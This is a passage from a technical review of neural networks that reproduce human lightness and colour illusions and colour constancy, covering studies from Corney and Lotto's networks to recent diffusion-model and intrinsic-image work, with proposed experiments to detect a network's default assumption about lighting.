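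The explanation fits the dark surrounds but not the light ones. A surround with a luminance of 1 must be a white surface in full light. Since light changes gradually in this world, the patch should be in nearly full light too, with a reflectance close to 0.5. The networks estimated about 0.33, and a surface that dark could not produce a luminance of 0.5 under any light in the training scenes. The same thing happened with patches inside concentric rings, where the average luminance was 0.5 in both images and only the arrangement differed. The networks estimated 0.74 when the nearest ring was dark and 0.32 when it was light. So half of the illusion is not a reasonable guess about an ambiguous image, but looks more like a rough rule ("brighter surroundings, darker surface") that a network with four intermediate units kept applying where it no longer held.

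The results for uniform fields support the idea of a learned prior better. When the whole image had one luminance, the networks reported a reflectance that rose roughly as luminance to the power 0.334. For people who judge a patch against black, the exponent is usually between 0.33 and 0.5. An exponent of 0.334 means that doubling the luminance raises the reported reflectance by about 26%, so the networks had neither a single fixed default illuminance nor a constant answer.

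A simplified version of the training world shows roughly how steeply a Bayesian estimate should rise. Suppose reflectance and illuminance are independent and each is evenly spread between 0 and 1. For a luminance *S*, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is

(1 − *S*) / (−ln *S*).

This gives 0.39, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.90 for luminances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.4. This comparison is the closest the experiment comes to measuring a prior, but the agreement is only rough, because blurring made the real illuminances less evenly spread. The S-shaped curves in the network could also flatten its response.

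The networks also gave human-like responses to several other figures, including Mach bands, where a smooth ramp from dark to light seems to have a bright line at one end and a dark line at the other. These responses add little because, as Corney and Lotto acknowledge, any system in which neighbouring units inhibit each other will produce most of them.

### White's illusion and the foreground layer

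White's illusion is a harder case because the perceived shade shifts toward the neighbouring shade, which vision scientists call assimilation, rather than away from it, which they call contrast. The figure has alternating black and white stripes, with a grey bar replacing part of a white stripe and an identical grey bar replacing part of a black one. The bar in the white stripe has black along both long sides, so contrast should make it look pale, but people see it as the darker of the two.

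The networks showed both brightness contrast and White's illusion, which was weaker when the stripes were wider, as it is in people. Corney and Lotto attribute White's illusion to the foreground strips in the two-layer scenes. In such scenes, a neighbouring surface may be at a different depth and under a different light, and its luminance is then no guide to the light on the target. On this account, the networks had learned to discount the black stripes on either side of the grey bar and to judge the bar against the white stripe it interrupts. Corney and Lotto don't claim that the networks represented depth, and think it highly unlikely that they did so explicitly.

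Another group of networks, trained without the foreground layer to test the explanation, kept lightness constancy and brightness contrast but lost White's illusion. Since the network design and training method were the same, the difference must come from the scenes. This simple form of the retraining control is the best evidence in the study that the training world sets the default, here the assumption that neighbouring surfaces share the same light. Two other findings fit this explanation: networks with 1 to 50 intermediate units were about equally accurate, and the illusions got stronger as training reduced the error on ordinary scenes.

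However, Corney and Lotto report the crucial control only as unpublished data, without numbers. Besides changing the lighting, the strips added long straight edges and bar shapes that scenes made only of discs don't have. A better control would keep the strips but put them under the same light as the background. If White's illusion still appeared, separate lighting could not be the reason.

### Daylight, underwater and grey training images

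Hernández-Cámara, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of color discrimination in humans and image segmentation networks*, varied the photographs used to train segmentation networks, which assign every pixel to a category such as "road" or "car". They trained two designs on each of three collections: daylight street scenes, underwater scenes, and pet photographs converted to grey. One design included an extra operation, modelled on biology, that scales each unit's response by the activity of its neighbours.

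They then recoloured the test images as if coloured light had fallen on the scene, and recorded which colours of light changed the segmentation score by less than a set amount, such as 3%. On a colour chart, these colours form a tolerance region. For the daylight networks it was an ellipse, long in the yellow-blue direction and narrow in the red-green direction. The region of colours that people can't tell apart from white has a similar shape. The underwater and grey-image networks had much larger and rounder regions. Network design made little difference by comparison.

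Hernández-Cámara and colleagues suggest that the ellipse reflects natural daylight, which varies mostly between yellowish and bluish, so a network trained on outdoor images has to handle changes in that direction. This is plausible, and it supports the general claim that training images shape a network's response to light. The evidence is weaker than a retraining experiment would provide, because the image collections also differ in their objects and number of categories. There was only one network for each combination of design and collection, and the very small p-values come from resampling the test images, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ.

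The grey-image networks tolerated a strong tint over a grey photograph, but their scores fell by an average of 12% on the original colour versions of the pet photographs. They were therefore indifferent only to a single colour spread over the whole image. A tolerance region, much like a constancy score, measures how far the light can change before performance suffers. It does not show the network's default, which is the light it would assume if it had no cues.

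### Later work on photographs

The 2007 networks are outdated as models of vision because they handled only 400 grey pixels and a single task, but the basic finding has held up in larger networks. In *A deep convolutional neural network trained for lightness constancy is susceptible to lightness illusions* (2025), Patel, Flachot, Murray and their collaborators at York University trained a modern network to estimate reflectance and found that it was also susceptible to classic illusions. However, Flachot and colleagues found that networks of this type achieve constancy differently from people, so being susceptible to the same illusions doesn't imply using the same method.

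Networks with no training in reflectance also show illusions. In *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) trained six convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, to remove noise, blur or both from photographs. These networks output images, so a tester can compare the output at two physically identical patches. The output shifted in the same direction as human perception in about 80% of cases. A separate 17-layer network for removing noise showed almost no illusions because it returned the figures nearly unchanged.

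The result depended on how the networks' responses were measured. Gomez-Villa and colleagues also ran a matching test, looking for the colour that, on a neutral background, gave the same response as a patch on a coloured background. People's matches in this test show contrast, shifting away from the background colour, but the six networks' matches shifted toward it. The networks would have seemed considerably more human-like to a tester who looked only at the output images.

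Diffusion models produce images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. In *The Art of Deception*, Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran this process backwards, a technique called inversion. They moved an existing picture step by step toward noise and tracked the patches of interest. They started with two identical grey squares, one on white and one on black. Within a few steps, the square on white had become darker than the one on black.

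The next test used 22,366 grey images in which people see some region as darker than it is. After ten steps of inversion, the region had darkened in all of the images, and in 84% of them by enough to pass a stricter threshold. An established filter model of human vision scored 72% and 37% on the same two measures. The image compressor that forms the first stage of the diffusion model scored 73% on the lenient measure by itself, which makes the perfect score less impressive than it looks. The score also measures only the region that should darken, so a model that darkened the whole picture would pass.

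Gomez-Villa and colleagues ran a more convincing test, with people. They used a diffusion model to generate new pictures in which two identical patches should look different. Fifteen observers called the patches different in 64% of cases on average, compared with 13% for control pictures. The model had evidently captured something about human vision from photographs without labels for reflectance or lighting.

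### Vision-language models and the missing training cases

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, may have been trained on text about the famous illusions. To get around this, in *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024) generated 19,000 new images, half with an illusion and half without, and used the judgements of 241 people to sort them. After being trained to compare colours on images without illusions, the models got more than 75% of such images right, but did much worse on the illusions.

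When asked about pixel values in contrast illusions, the model LLaVA-1.5 gave the physically correct answer 35% of the time, the typical human answer 41% of the time, and an answer that matched neither the rest of the time. Asking about human perception instead barely changed the results. Mao and colleagues then trained the model on both kinds of question, after which it gave the physical answer 84% of the time when asked about pixel values and the human answer 79% of the time when asked about perception. These figures are for models from 2024 and earlier and may not hold for current ones.

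To test whether language was responsible, Mao and colleagues trained image-only classifiers on 6,000 simple pictures. Each showed two rectangles on a background that was brighter on one side, and the classifier had to report which rectangle was darker or that they were the same. The classifiers scored over 95% on new pictures without illusions and lower on 1,000 pictures with them, so the difficulty can arise without any text.

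But the training set contained only pictures without illusions, which by definition are those where the pixels and human perception agree. Every training example therefore fits both "compare the pixels" and "answer as a person would", and none distinguishes the two rules. A classifier that takes the background into account could score perfectly in training and fail on the illusions without any assumption about light. The reported accuracy also measures only agreement with the pixels, so a lower score doesn't show that the classifiers erred in the same direction as people. Adding a few hundred illusion pictures with physically correct labels to the training set would show whether the classifiers can learn to compare pixels when the training examples require it.

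### Do the illusions require an estimate of the lighting?

The rival explanation is that lightness illusions need no estimate of the light. In one version, simple filters that compare each point with its neighbourhood are enough, as in *An exponential filter model predicts lightness illusions* (2015). The photograph-cleaning networks lend this version support, because Gomez-Villa and colleagues found that a single fixed linear filter captured about 94% of the response of one such network to natural images. In *Edge-based natural image reconstruction provides a unified account of many lightness illusions*, Saha, Konkle and Alvarez (2026) trained networks to rebuild photographs from their edges, and these networks reproduced a wide range of illusions. According to another version of the preprint, *A Unified Account of Lightness Illusions via Edge-Based Reconstruction of Natural Images*, researchers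 had thought that some of these illusions required inference about light sources.

The other version is statistical. In *Color Visual Illusions*, Hirsch and Tal (2020) trained a network to calculate how probable any small patch of a photograph is. They then tried all 256 possible values for a target while keeping its surroundings fixed, and calculated what share of the probability lay at or below the target's actual value. A higher share predicts a lighter appearance. For example, if 80% of the probability lies at or below a certain grey in dark surroundings but only 30% does in light surroundings, that grey should look lighter in the dark surroundings. The method predicts both brightness contrast and White's illusion without representing reflectance or illuminance.

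Corney and Lotto point out that the best-known filter model does not reproduce the asymmetry of brightness contrast, although its designers proposed a fix. *Relationships among lightness illusions uncovered by analyses of individual differences* (2025) found that three leading filter models are biased towards contrast illusions and fail to predict how strong different illusions are. These objections apply only to particular filters. The 2007 networks are themselves little more than four filters and a way of combining them, so the disagreement is about where the filters' weights come from and what they accomplish.

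Given current findings, an illusion alone is weak evidence of a default assumption about lighting, because many systems without one make the same errors. The loss of White's illusion after a change in the training scenes is stronger evidence, but the strips changed the images' statistics as well as the lighting, so those statistics could also explain the loss.

A cleaner test would keep the images identical and change only what the network learns to report. Dead-leaves scenes allow this because each luminance is the product of an abrupt map and a gradual map, and either map can serve as reflectance. One group of networks would learn to report the abrupt map at the centre of the image, and another the gradual map. An explanation based only on image statistics predicts the same errors in both groups. If the errors instead come from separating luminance into surface and light, brightness contrast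 should reverse in the group that reports the gradual map. A bright surround would then raise the network's answer, because a gradual map that is high in the surround is likely to be high at the centre too.

This would show that the learned relation between scene and image matters, but not that a network estimates the lighting to reach its answer. Testing that requires pairs of pictures that are identical around the target and differ only in a distant cue, such as an object that might be casting a shadow on the target. The tester would first run the filter and patch-probability models on each pair and keep only the pairs for which they predict no difference. A network that estimates lighting should still report different reflectances for the target. If it also outputs illuminance, a 20% increase in reported reflectance should come with a decrease of about 17% in reported illuminance, since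 their product has to match the same luminance.

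## Colour-constancy networks when cues to the light are removed

Experiments that remove cues have shown fairly well which cues a few networks use to correct for the colour of the light when judging surface colours. They have hardly tested which light a network assumes when no cue is left, mostly because the altered images still contain evidence about the light.

### Training under one light or many

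In *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify the surface colour of an object floating in a computer-generated room. The object had one of 2,115 shapes and one of 1,600 colours from the Munsell system, a standard set of colour samples. A ceiling lamp lit the room with one of 279 natural lights (278 according to the paper's abstract). Six patches on the back wall kept the same surface colours in every image, so their appearance gave extra evidence about the light.

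The network had to choose the right sample out of 1,600, so a random guess would be right 0.06% of the time. It couldn't identify the sample from the colour in the image alone, because the lights often shifted the object's colour by more than the difference between neighbouring samples. A control group of networks had the same design but trained only on images lit by D65, a standard daylight. Each group had ten networks. On new objects under the kind of lighting they had trained with, the one-light networks chose the right sample 86% of the time and the many-light networks 76%, which makes sense because the many-light task was harder.

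The main test used four new lights, all equally far from neutral on a colour chart. Blue and yellow lay along the range of natural daylight, and red and green lay to either side of it. The many-light networks performed well, with a median constancy index of 1. The one-light networks had a median accuracy of zero, and most of their index scores were negative, meaning their errors were larger than the colour shift caused by the light.

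The one-light networks come closest here to having a known default. They were trained only under D65, so their training did not reward learning cues to the light, and they should treat every image as if it were lit by D65. A network that did only this would score about 0, so the negative scores show that the new lights also caused errors of some other kind.

### What happens without the patches

Flachot and colleagues then altered the test images, without retraining the networks. The results for the many-light networks were:

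| Test image | Median accuracy | Median constancy index |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered room | 75% | 1.0 |
| Wall patches removed | 40% | 0.6 |
| Wall patches coloured as if under D65 | 25% | 0.2 |
| Whole room under D65, object under the test light | 0% | −0.5 |

The networks clearly used the patches. Hiding only the red patch lowered accuracy by an average of 9.9 points and hiding only the yellow one lowered it by 8.9, while hiding only the white one lowered it by just 0.1. Flachot and colleagues point out that if the drop were a general reaction to unfamiliar images, it would not depend so much on which patch was missing.

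But the ten networks relied on the patches to very different degrees. Removing all six reduced one network's accuracy by only 20% and another's by 60%, although both had the same design and training images. Four networks with other designs kept a median index of 1 even when the patches had the wrong colours, so they must have got their information about the light from elsewhere in the room. The training images alone therefore do not determine which cues a network will use.

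The last row of the table doesn't measure the default, because the room in these images provides strong, false evidence for D65. Flachot and colleagues cut out an object lit by one of the test lights and pasted it into a room lit by D65. Any network that relies on the object's surroundings will answer as if D65 were the light, but it might assume something quite different without the room. Pasting the same object into rooms under several other lights, and onto a background with no information about the light, would separate the effect of the room from the default.

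It is also hard to determine which light these networks assume, because they may not estimate one. Flachot and colleagues calculated how well an ideal program would do if it knew the exact colour of the lamp and corrected the whole image for it. Its median index was only 0.65, partly because light bouncing between the walls and the object makes the lighting uneven. The networks did better, which suggests that they correct for the light locally. A tester would have to infer the assumed light from the networks' answers about surfaces.

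### Does daylight get special treatment?

The many-light networks did better when the test light was a natural daylight colour (yellow or blue). Their average constancy index ranged from 0.86 under yellow light to 0.64 under red, and was higher under blue than green. Flachot and colleagues take this as confirmation that people also do better with daylight because of the range of lights they experience.

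The experiment leaves two gaps, however. First, the blue and yellow test lights were within the range of the training lights, while red was 7.9 units from the nearest training light and green 4.5 (a difference of about 2.3 is just noticeable). The networks may do worse with red and green because they extrapolate badly. A prior should matter more when cues are weak, so if the networks have one, the advantage for daylight should grow once the patches are gone, but Flachot and colleagues report this comparison only for the unaltered room. Second, they trained no networks on lights that vary mainly between red and green. If the training lights are responsible, those networks should do better with red and green.

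The human evidence is mixed. *Specular highlights improve color constancy when other cues are weakened* (Wedge-Roberts, Aston and colleagues, 2020) reviews several studies that found a preference for daylight. Pearce and colleagues (2014) found that people are less sensitive to changes in the light along the daylight range than between red and green, which implies that they compensate better for daylight changes. Delahunt and Brainard (2004) found that constancy was best under bluish daylight, but the effect was robust only when the colours next to the target carried no information, as a prior would predict. Weiss and colleagues came closest to identifying a default light, because their observers' grey settings were skewed toward blue under other lights.

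Wedge-Roberts and colleagues found no advantage for daylight in their own three experiments. People adjusted a patch until it looked grey in computer-generated scenes with matte or glossy shapes. When a multicoloured patchwork replaced the plain background, constancy got worse and glossy highlights began to help, so the other cues had evidently become weaker, but daylight still didn't help. I would expect these conditions to reveal a strong daylight prior if any would.

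### People and a network in the same scenes

Heidari-Gorji and colleagues compared a network with people more directly, using the same virtual scenes for both. People wearing a headset saw a grey lizard under neutral light, in either an office or an outdoor landscape, and memorised how it looked. The scene then appeared under one of five lights, one of them neutral. After a minute to adapt, they had to pick the original out of five lizards. One had the original's surface colour, so choosing it meant perfect constancy. Another reflected the same light to the eye as the original had under neutral light, so choosing it meant no constancy. Two more lay in between, and the fifth overshot perfect constancy. Ten people did the task in each scene, making 30 choices per light.

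The experiment targeted three cues:

- **Local surround:** the lizards sat on a leaf whose colour in the image stayed the same under every light.
- **Brightest patch:** the scene contained a bright object that always looked neutral.
- **Scene average:** the experimenters either added objects coloured opposite to the light or recoloured the existing surfaces, so that the average shifted away from the light's colour.

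The scene-average changes put cues in conflict, while the other two changes each remove a cue. The scene-average changes should therefore have larger effects, even if all three cues have equal weight.

The network, already trained on other computer-generated images, estimates a surface colour for every pixel. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues kept its encoder fixed and retrained its decoder, the part that turns the encoder's numbers into surface colours, on unaltered images of the office and the landscape. They penalised errors on vivid colours more heavily, because most surfaces in natural images are close to grey and a network trained with plain squared error can get a low error by making every colour duller. This probably also affects the network's defaults, since it weakens the tendency to estimate surfaces as grey.

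The network's "match" comes from the interpolation described earlier, between the two lizards whose estimated colours are closest to grey. Each estimate is averaged over all the positions where the lizard appeared, then projected onto the line between the no-constancy and perfect-constancy colours. Suppose the perfect-constancy lizard is 3 units from grey and its neighbour, at 67% constancy, is 1 unit from grey. The match is then a quarter of the way from the neighbour to the perfect-constancy lizard, which gives a constancy index of 75%.

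The changes in the index, in percentage points relative to the unaltered scenes, were:

| Change to the scene | People, indoors | Network, indoors | People, outdoors | Network, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene average: surfaces recoloured | −75.7 | −87.1 | −72.9 | −78.4 |
| Scene average: objects added | −23.3 | −37.1 | −13.6 | −64.0 |
| Local surround | −23.8 | −17.0 | −14.4 | −16.1 |
| Brightest patch | −8.0 | −0.1 | −1.4 | −11.2 |

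Recolouring the surfaces impaired colour constancy by far the most, in both people and the network. The brightest patch mattered little, possibly because many of the network's test images didn't include the constant bright object. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues use this to explain why the brightest-patch rule also kept working after the change, and suggest that people, who look around a scene bit by bit, may have missed the object in a similar way.

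The largest gap between the network and people is for added objects outdoors, where the network lost 64 points and people lost 14. In that condition, however, the network gave the five lizards nearly the same colour, which makes the index unstable. If the two distances in the example above were 0.03 and 0.01 units, swapping them would move the index from 75% to 92%, even though the network's output would hardly have changed. It is therefore unclear how much the network really differs from people in this condition.

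### How close is the agreement?

Heidari-Gorji and colleagues also calculated an overall agreement score for the network and six other methods. They measured how closely each method's constancy scores matched the average human scores, then divided that by how well people agreed with one another. In their preprint, the agreement score was 0.76 for the network and about 0.57 for the next-best methods, two simple formulas for estimating the light. In the published version, these scores are 1.1 and about 0.82.

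Almost all of this increase comes from the human benchmark, which dropped from 0.931 to 0.632. Multiplying the scores by their benchmarks gives a raw agreement of about 0.7 for the network and 0.5 for the formulas in both versions. The network's lead is therefore the same, but a score above 1 does not indicate near-perfect agreement.

The network's lead over the formulas also comes mostly from outdoor scenes. Indoors, the network's scores correlated at 0.79 with people's, compared with 0.77 and 0.76 for the two formulas, and one formula had a smaller error than the network. Outdoors, the correlation was 0.68 for the network and 0.49 for the better formula.

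A more serious limitation is that the decoder had trained on these two scenes under all five lights, whereas the formulas had not. The network may have learned what colour the office walls and the grass should be, and then failed when those colours changed. This is possible even though, as Heidari-Gorji and colleagues stress, it never trained on the altered scenes and so was not fitted to them directly. Testing it in a third scene would show how much of the agreement depends on familiar surfaces.

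### Leaves of four colours

A second experiment repeated the leaf test with khaki, rose, purple and teal leaves. People lost constancy mainly when the light's colour was opposite to the leaf's. With a purple leaf indoors, for example, their index fell by 26 points under yellow light but rose by about 4 under blue and red. Even when the leaf's colour is constant, therefore, the particular colour influences people's choices.

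The network's losses hardly depended on whether the light was similar or opposite to the leaf. They were 3.1 and 3.9 points indoors, and 24.6 and 27.6 points outdoors. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues describe the outdoor results as a clear effect of direction in both people and the network, which seems to overstate the effect in the network.

These data also allow a rough test for a default light. The network picks the lizard that comes out closest to a fixed grey, so a default affects its match, whereas it would cancel if the network compared two patches. Suppose the cues have a weight of 60% and the default is a fifth of the way from neutral to the blue test light. The index would then be 68% under blue and 52% under an equally strong yellow. The average is still 60%, so the default shows up only in the gap between the two lights.

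The preprint lists the network's index for each light and leaf. Averaging over the four leaves should roughly cancel the effect of their colours:

| Outdoor scene | Blue | Yellow | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf changes with the light | 94% | 52% | 86% | 46% |
| Leaf stays constant | 70% | 20% | 64% | 21% |

A slight tint that the network adds to its output whatever the light would fit these numbers better than a strong default for purplish light, although the network could also just be better at recognising some lights than others. A default should have more influence when the cues are weaker. With the constant leaf, the average index for blue and yellow falls from 73% to 45%, so the weight on the default should double, from 27% to 55%. The gap between blue and yellow should also double, from 42 points to about 86, but it only reaches 50.

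### Ignoring ambiguous patches

White-balance networks estimate the colour of the light directly, so that a camera can remove a colour cast. *FC4* (Hu, Wang and Lin, 2017) describes one that is designed to account for ambiguity. The paper starts from the observation that a patch of wall that looks yellow could be a yellow wall in white light or a white wall in yellow light. A banana that looks yellow is more informative, because there are no white bananas it could be mistaken for.

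Their network estimates the light separately for many overlapping regions of a photograph and gives each estimate a confidence weight. It multiplies each estimate by its weight, adds up the results, and rescales the total to a standard length:

estimated light = normalise(Σ confidence × local estimate).

The network learns which regions are informative without being given labels for them. Training raises a region's confidence if its estimate brings the combined estimate closer to the true light, and lowers it if not. Faces, rich textures and shiny highlights generally get high confidence, and plain coloured areas get low. Compared with a version that treated all regions equally, the weighting reduced the average error on a standard set of photographs from 1.91 to 1.77 degrees, measured as the angle between the estimated and true colours of the light.

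Weighting each patch's estimate by its confidence is good for accuracy but can hide a default assumption about the light. Suppose a network assigns a confidence of 0.9 to a face in a photograph and 0.01 to each of nine patches of blank wall. The wall gets only 9% of the total weight, so its estimates barely affect the answer. If the photographer moves the camera until only the wall is visible, the wall gets 100% of the weight, because the confidences are rescaled to sum to 1. The network's answer for the whole image is then whatever light it assumes for blank walls, even though its confidence in that estimate is still low.

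That answer might be quite arbitrary. Hu and colleagues show that the training signal for each local estimate is proportional to its confidence, so training does little to correct the estimates for blank walls once their confidence is low. They see this as an advantage because it stops the network from learning noise. They also found that errors tend to be larger when average confidence is low, and suggest switching to a more robust method then, but leave this to future work.

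FC4 estimates the light separately for each region of an image, so a tester could look for a default by collecting its estimates for blank walls in ordinary photographs, without having to make special images. If these estimates cluster around one light while the true light varies, that light is a good candidate for the default.

### Photographs of a single colour

The obvious test is to show a white-balance network an image with only one colour. The closest published work uses real photographs dominated by one colour, such as a close-up of a painted wall. In *Dive into Illuminant Estimation from a Pure Color View*, Yue and Wei (2022) collected a set of these photographs and built a small network for them, with fewer than 500 parameters. Its errors on these photographs were significantly smaller than those of other methods. Yue and Wei note that earlier studies seldom tested such images, although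 they are common in daily life. *Color Constancy From a Pure Color View*, a follow-up from the same group, describes the 2022 work as the first study of colour constancy for these images.

These photographs are not completely uniform, and a small error doesn't reveal a network's default estimate of the light. No published test appears to show white-balance networks completely uniform fields and report their estimates. Such a test would be easy to run on Yue and Wei's network, which receives only four colours from each image: those of the maximal, mean, brightest and darkest pixels. In a uniform field all four are the same, so a tester could chart the network's estimate of the light for every possible field colour.

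A single field wouldn't be enough, because a yellow field might lead a network to assume a yellow light, a yellow surface or some of each. A network with a fixed default light would estimate the same light for every field. One following the grey-world rule would attribute the field's whole colour to the light. A Bayesian estimate would lie between these two. If surface colours vary twice as much as lights (in standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale), a field 10 units yellower than average should make the estimated light 2 units yellower and the estimated surface 8 units yellower.

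The network's default light is the colour of the field that it corrects to exactly grey, provided that surfaces in the training images average out to grey. A grey-world network corrects every field to grey, so the test would reveal an assumption about surfaces but no preferred light.

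## A lightness network that depends on shadows

The colour networks described so far each output either surface colours or the colour of the light, but the lightness network that Flachot and colleagues published in February 2026 outputs maps of both reflectance and illuminance. It depended heavily on cast shadows, which people viewing the same pictures hardly used. When every cue to the lighting was removed, its illuminance map was nearly even and it attributed extra brightness to the surface. This looks like a default assumption, but it could also be the correct interpretation of those pictures. Other networks of the same design learned to use noise from the rendering software as a cue to the light.

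### Two patches and one lamp

The test pictures showed a computer-generated room with two walls, a floor and 14 simple objects. The room also contained a reference cube and a match cube, each with a small patch on top. A large sphere shaded the reference cube from the lamp, while the match cube stood in the open. The lamp was outside the picture and had five settings: off, 0.35, 0.75, 1.5 and 3 in the software's units. A constant ambient light of 0.35 filled the scene. Only shading and shadows showed how strong the lamp was.

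The reference patch had a reflectance of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. People turned a mouse wheel to change the match patch in steps of 0.025 until the two patches looked the same shade of grey. Both levels of light were in the same picture, so people could not solve the task just by getting used to the overall brightness.

Every surface was matte, which kept luminance equal to reflectance times illuminance and let the screen show the full range of brightness. But it also ruled out glossy highlights, which can help people when other cues are weak. The objects stood in the same places in every picture, so all the results come from one layout.

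Flachot and colleagues made six versions of the scene:

| Version | Change to the picture | Evidence about the lamp that remained |
|---|---|---|
| All cues | None | All of it |
| Contrast silenced | Top of the match cube repainted so that both patches had equally bright surrounds | Shading and cast shadows |
| Shading removed | The 14 objects replaced | Shadows on the floor and walls |
| Shadows removed | The floor replaced | Shading on the objects, shadows on the walls |
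| Shading and shadows removed | The objects and floor replaced | The two cubes and the walls |
| No cues | Everything except the two patches replaced | None intended |

As with the shadowless floor described earlier, the replacement pixels came from a picture with the lamp off.

The contrast version instead changes the reflectance of the match cube's top. Suppose the match cube gets four times as much light as the reference cube, whose top has a reflectance of 0.2. The match cube's top then gets a reflectance of 0.05, so that both tops have the same luminance. An observer who judges each patch by its contrast with the surrounding surface will then equate luminances and match a reference patch with a reflectance of 0.4 to a patch of 0.1 on the match cube. The picture is still an ordinary rendering of a possible room with a darker cube in it, whereas the other four altered versions are composites.

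### Training the network

The network learned from 121,000 artificial scenes, each with 17 objects in random places. The objects' surfaces were plain or patterned, and the plain ones had reflectances between 0.05 and 0.90. Each scene had an ambient light and a directional light of random strength. Treating the three colour channels as separate grey images and adding flipped copies gave 1.45 million training images.

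A single encoder fed two decoders, one for each map. Training penalised errors in both maps, weighting reflectance errors four times as heavily, and also penalised any mismatch between the picture and the product of the two maps. Flachot and colleagues trained the network three times from different random starting weights.

On new scenes of the same kind, the median error in reflectance was 0.028. Three older models of human lightness and brightness perception did worse on these scenes than a simple rescaling of the luminances.

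### Shadows for the network, contrast for people

Nine people took part, but Flachot and colleagues excluded two from the analysis. One had poor constancy in every version, and the other, the study's first author, had unusually good constancy in some. The remaining seven had an average Thouless ratio of 0.32 with all cues present. The ratio fell to 0.09 when local contrast was uninformative and to 0.04 with no cues. Removing shading and shadows made little difference, and several people said afterwards they had not noticed the shadows were sometimes missing.

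The network scored 0.79 with all cues. The paper's section on the network gives the human average as 0.38 rather than 0.32, without explaining the discrepancy, but both figures are far below the network's score. The paper reports the network's other conditions in a graph and significance tests, without printing the ratios. Silencing contrast had no significant effect (p = 0.23), although a test based on three training runs could miss a moderate drop. Removing the floor's shadows made constancy substantially worse. In an earlier conference abstract, *Deep learning models for lightness constancy can exploit both natural lighting cues and rendering artifacts*, Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2024) reported a 50% loss for a network trained on the same type of image.

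With all cues present, or with only contrast silenced, the network's two maps correctly showed less light on the reference cube than on the match cube, and about the same reflectance for the two patches. Without the floor's shadows, they showed about the same light on both cubes and a much paler match patch. So a shadow on the floor had been affecting the network's estimate of the light on a cube some distance away.

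Removing the shadows, unlike silencing contrast, produced a physically impossible picture, so the network might have failed because the composites were strange. This explanation is plausible because an earlier network from the same group, described in *An intrinsic image network evaluated as a model of human lightness perception* (Murray, Brainard and colleagues, 2023), failed a matching task with unfamiliar images. But the networks trained on noisy images, discussed below, kept nearly all their constancy after the same edit to the floor, so the edit alone does not make a network of this design fail. Pointing the camera so that the floor is out of view would be a cleaner test, because it would remove the shadows without creating an impossible scene.

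The network also had much weaker constancy when the reference patch had a reflectance of 0.6. Flachot and colleagues attribute this partly to the network's illuminance map, which showed too much light on the reference cube, but they don't know why. In the earlier simple model of matching, a constant error would move the whole line of matches up or down without changing its slope. So the error can explain the lower ratio only if it varied with the lamp's setting, or if the network behaves differently from that model.

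The network's advantage over people may not extend beyond these pictures. *Realism and Features Supporting Lightness Constancy in Virtual Scenes* (Patel, 2024) gives about 0.8 as a typical human ratio in rich, natural-looking scenes, and reports lower constancy on a flat screen than with real surfaces in the same task. In another of the dissertation's tasks, where surfaces faced the light at different angles, a simulated observer with no means of estimating the light scored 0.43 by converting luminance directly into a match. The human average of 0.32 is therefore compatible with not estimating the light.

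The network's reliance on shadows is easier to explain. Shadows were an unusually reliable cue in its training scenes because they always had sharp edges and there was only one directional light. Flachot and colleagues suggest blurring or removing the shadow edges in those scenes, which might make a network rely more on local contrast, as people do. This experiment would show whether the reliance on shadows comes from the training scenes or from the network's design.

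All three training runs used the same design, so they provide little evidence about other networks. Patel, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared four types of encoder in *Comparing Deep Neural Network Architectures as Models of Human Lightness and Illusion Perception* and found that similar image regions, often shadowed ones, were responsible for illusions in all four. They tested illusions rather than matching with cues removed, so the result only indirectly supports a general reliance on shadows.

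### Is even lighting a default or the correct reading?

In the no-cue pictures, the network predicted almost even light everywhere and a much higher reflectance for the match patch than for the reference patch. Suppose the reference patch has a reflectance of 0.4 under 1 unit of light, and the match patch has a reflectance of 0.2 under 4 units. Their luminances are 0.4 and 0.8. If the light were even, these luminances would mean that the match patch has twice the reflectance of the reference patch, although it actually has half.

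A default assumption of even lighting would produce this error, but the network could also have inferred even lighting from the image. Missing shading and shadows are evidence of it, as on an overcast day. To attribute the extra brightness to the lamp, the network would have to infer a beam that covers exactly the patch and nothing around it. The ambient and directional lights in the training scenes could hardly produce such a beam.

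Uniform lighting therefore explains the pixels best. A real, uniformly lit room with a pale match patch could produce the same image, as long as no patch needed a reflectance above 1. The network's answer is wrong only when judged against how the experimenters made the image. Flachot and colleagues expected no constancy here.

The Thouless ratio cannot settle the question. If nothing in a picture indicates which patch gets more light, an observer should see two equally bright patches as the same shade, regardless of how uneven it expects lighting to be. Imagine one observer that assumes even light and another that always splits a brightness difference equally between surface and light, on a logarithmic scale:

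| Observer | Reported surface ratio for luminances of 0.4 and 0.8 | Reported light ratio | Thouless ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes even light | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Splits the difference | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

Both observers equate luminances when making a match, so both score 0, and only their estimates of surface and light distinguish them. The network's maps resemble the first observer's, which makes them better evidence than its score. But they don't show whether the network estimates even light by default or because the shadows are missing.

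Other defaults are possible. *A model of lightness perception guided by probabilistic assumptions about lighting and reflectance* (Murray, 2020) presents a model that reproduces several features of human lightness perception. One of its assumptions is that light varies over a much wider range than reflectance. An observer with this assumption alone would tend to attribute a difference in brightness mostly to the light. For example, if light has twice the standard deviation of reflectance on a logarithmic scale and varies independently at the two patches, a Bayesian observer would explain luminances of 0.4 and 0.8 by a light ratio of 1.74 and a reflectance ratio of 1.15.

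A better test for the default would remove the evidence for even lighting as well as the evidence against it, for example by cropping the picture to the two patches on a plain background. To help interpret the answers, researchers could retrain one group of networks on rooms where the lamp is usually off, and another on rooms where it is usually strong and casts large shadows. Both groups should still report even light for the original no-cue pictures, because the shadows are missing. On the cropped pictures, a learned default would make the second group attribute more of the brightness difference to the light.

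### Noise that reveals the light

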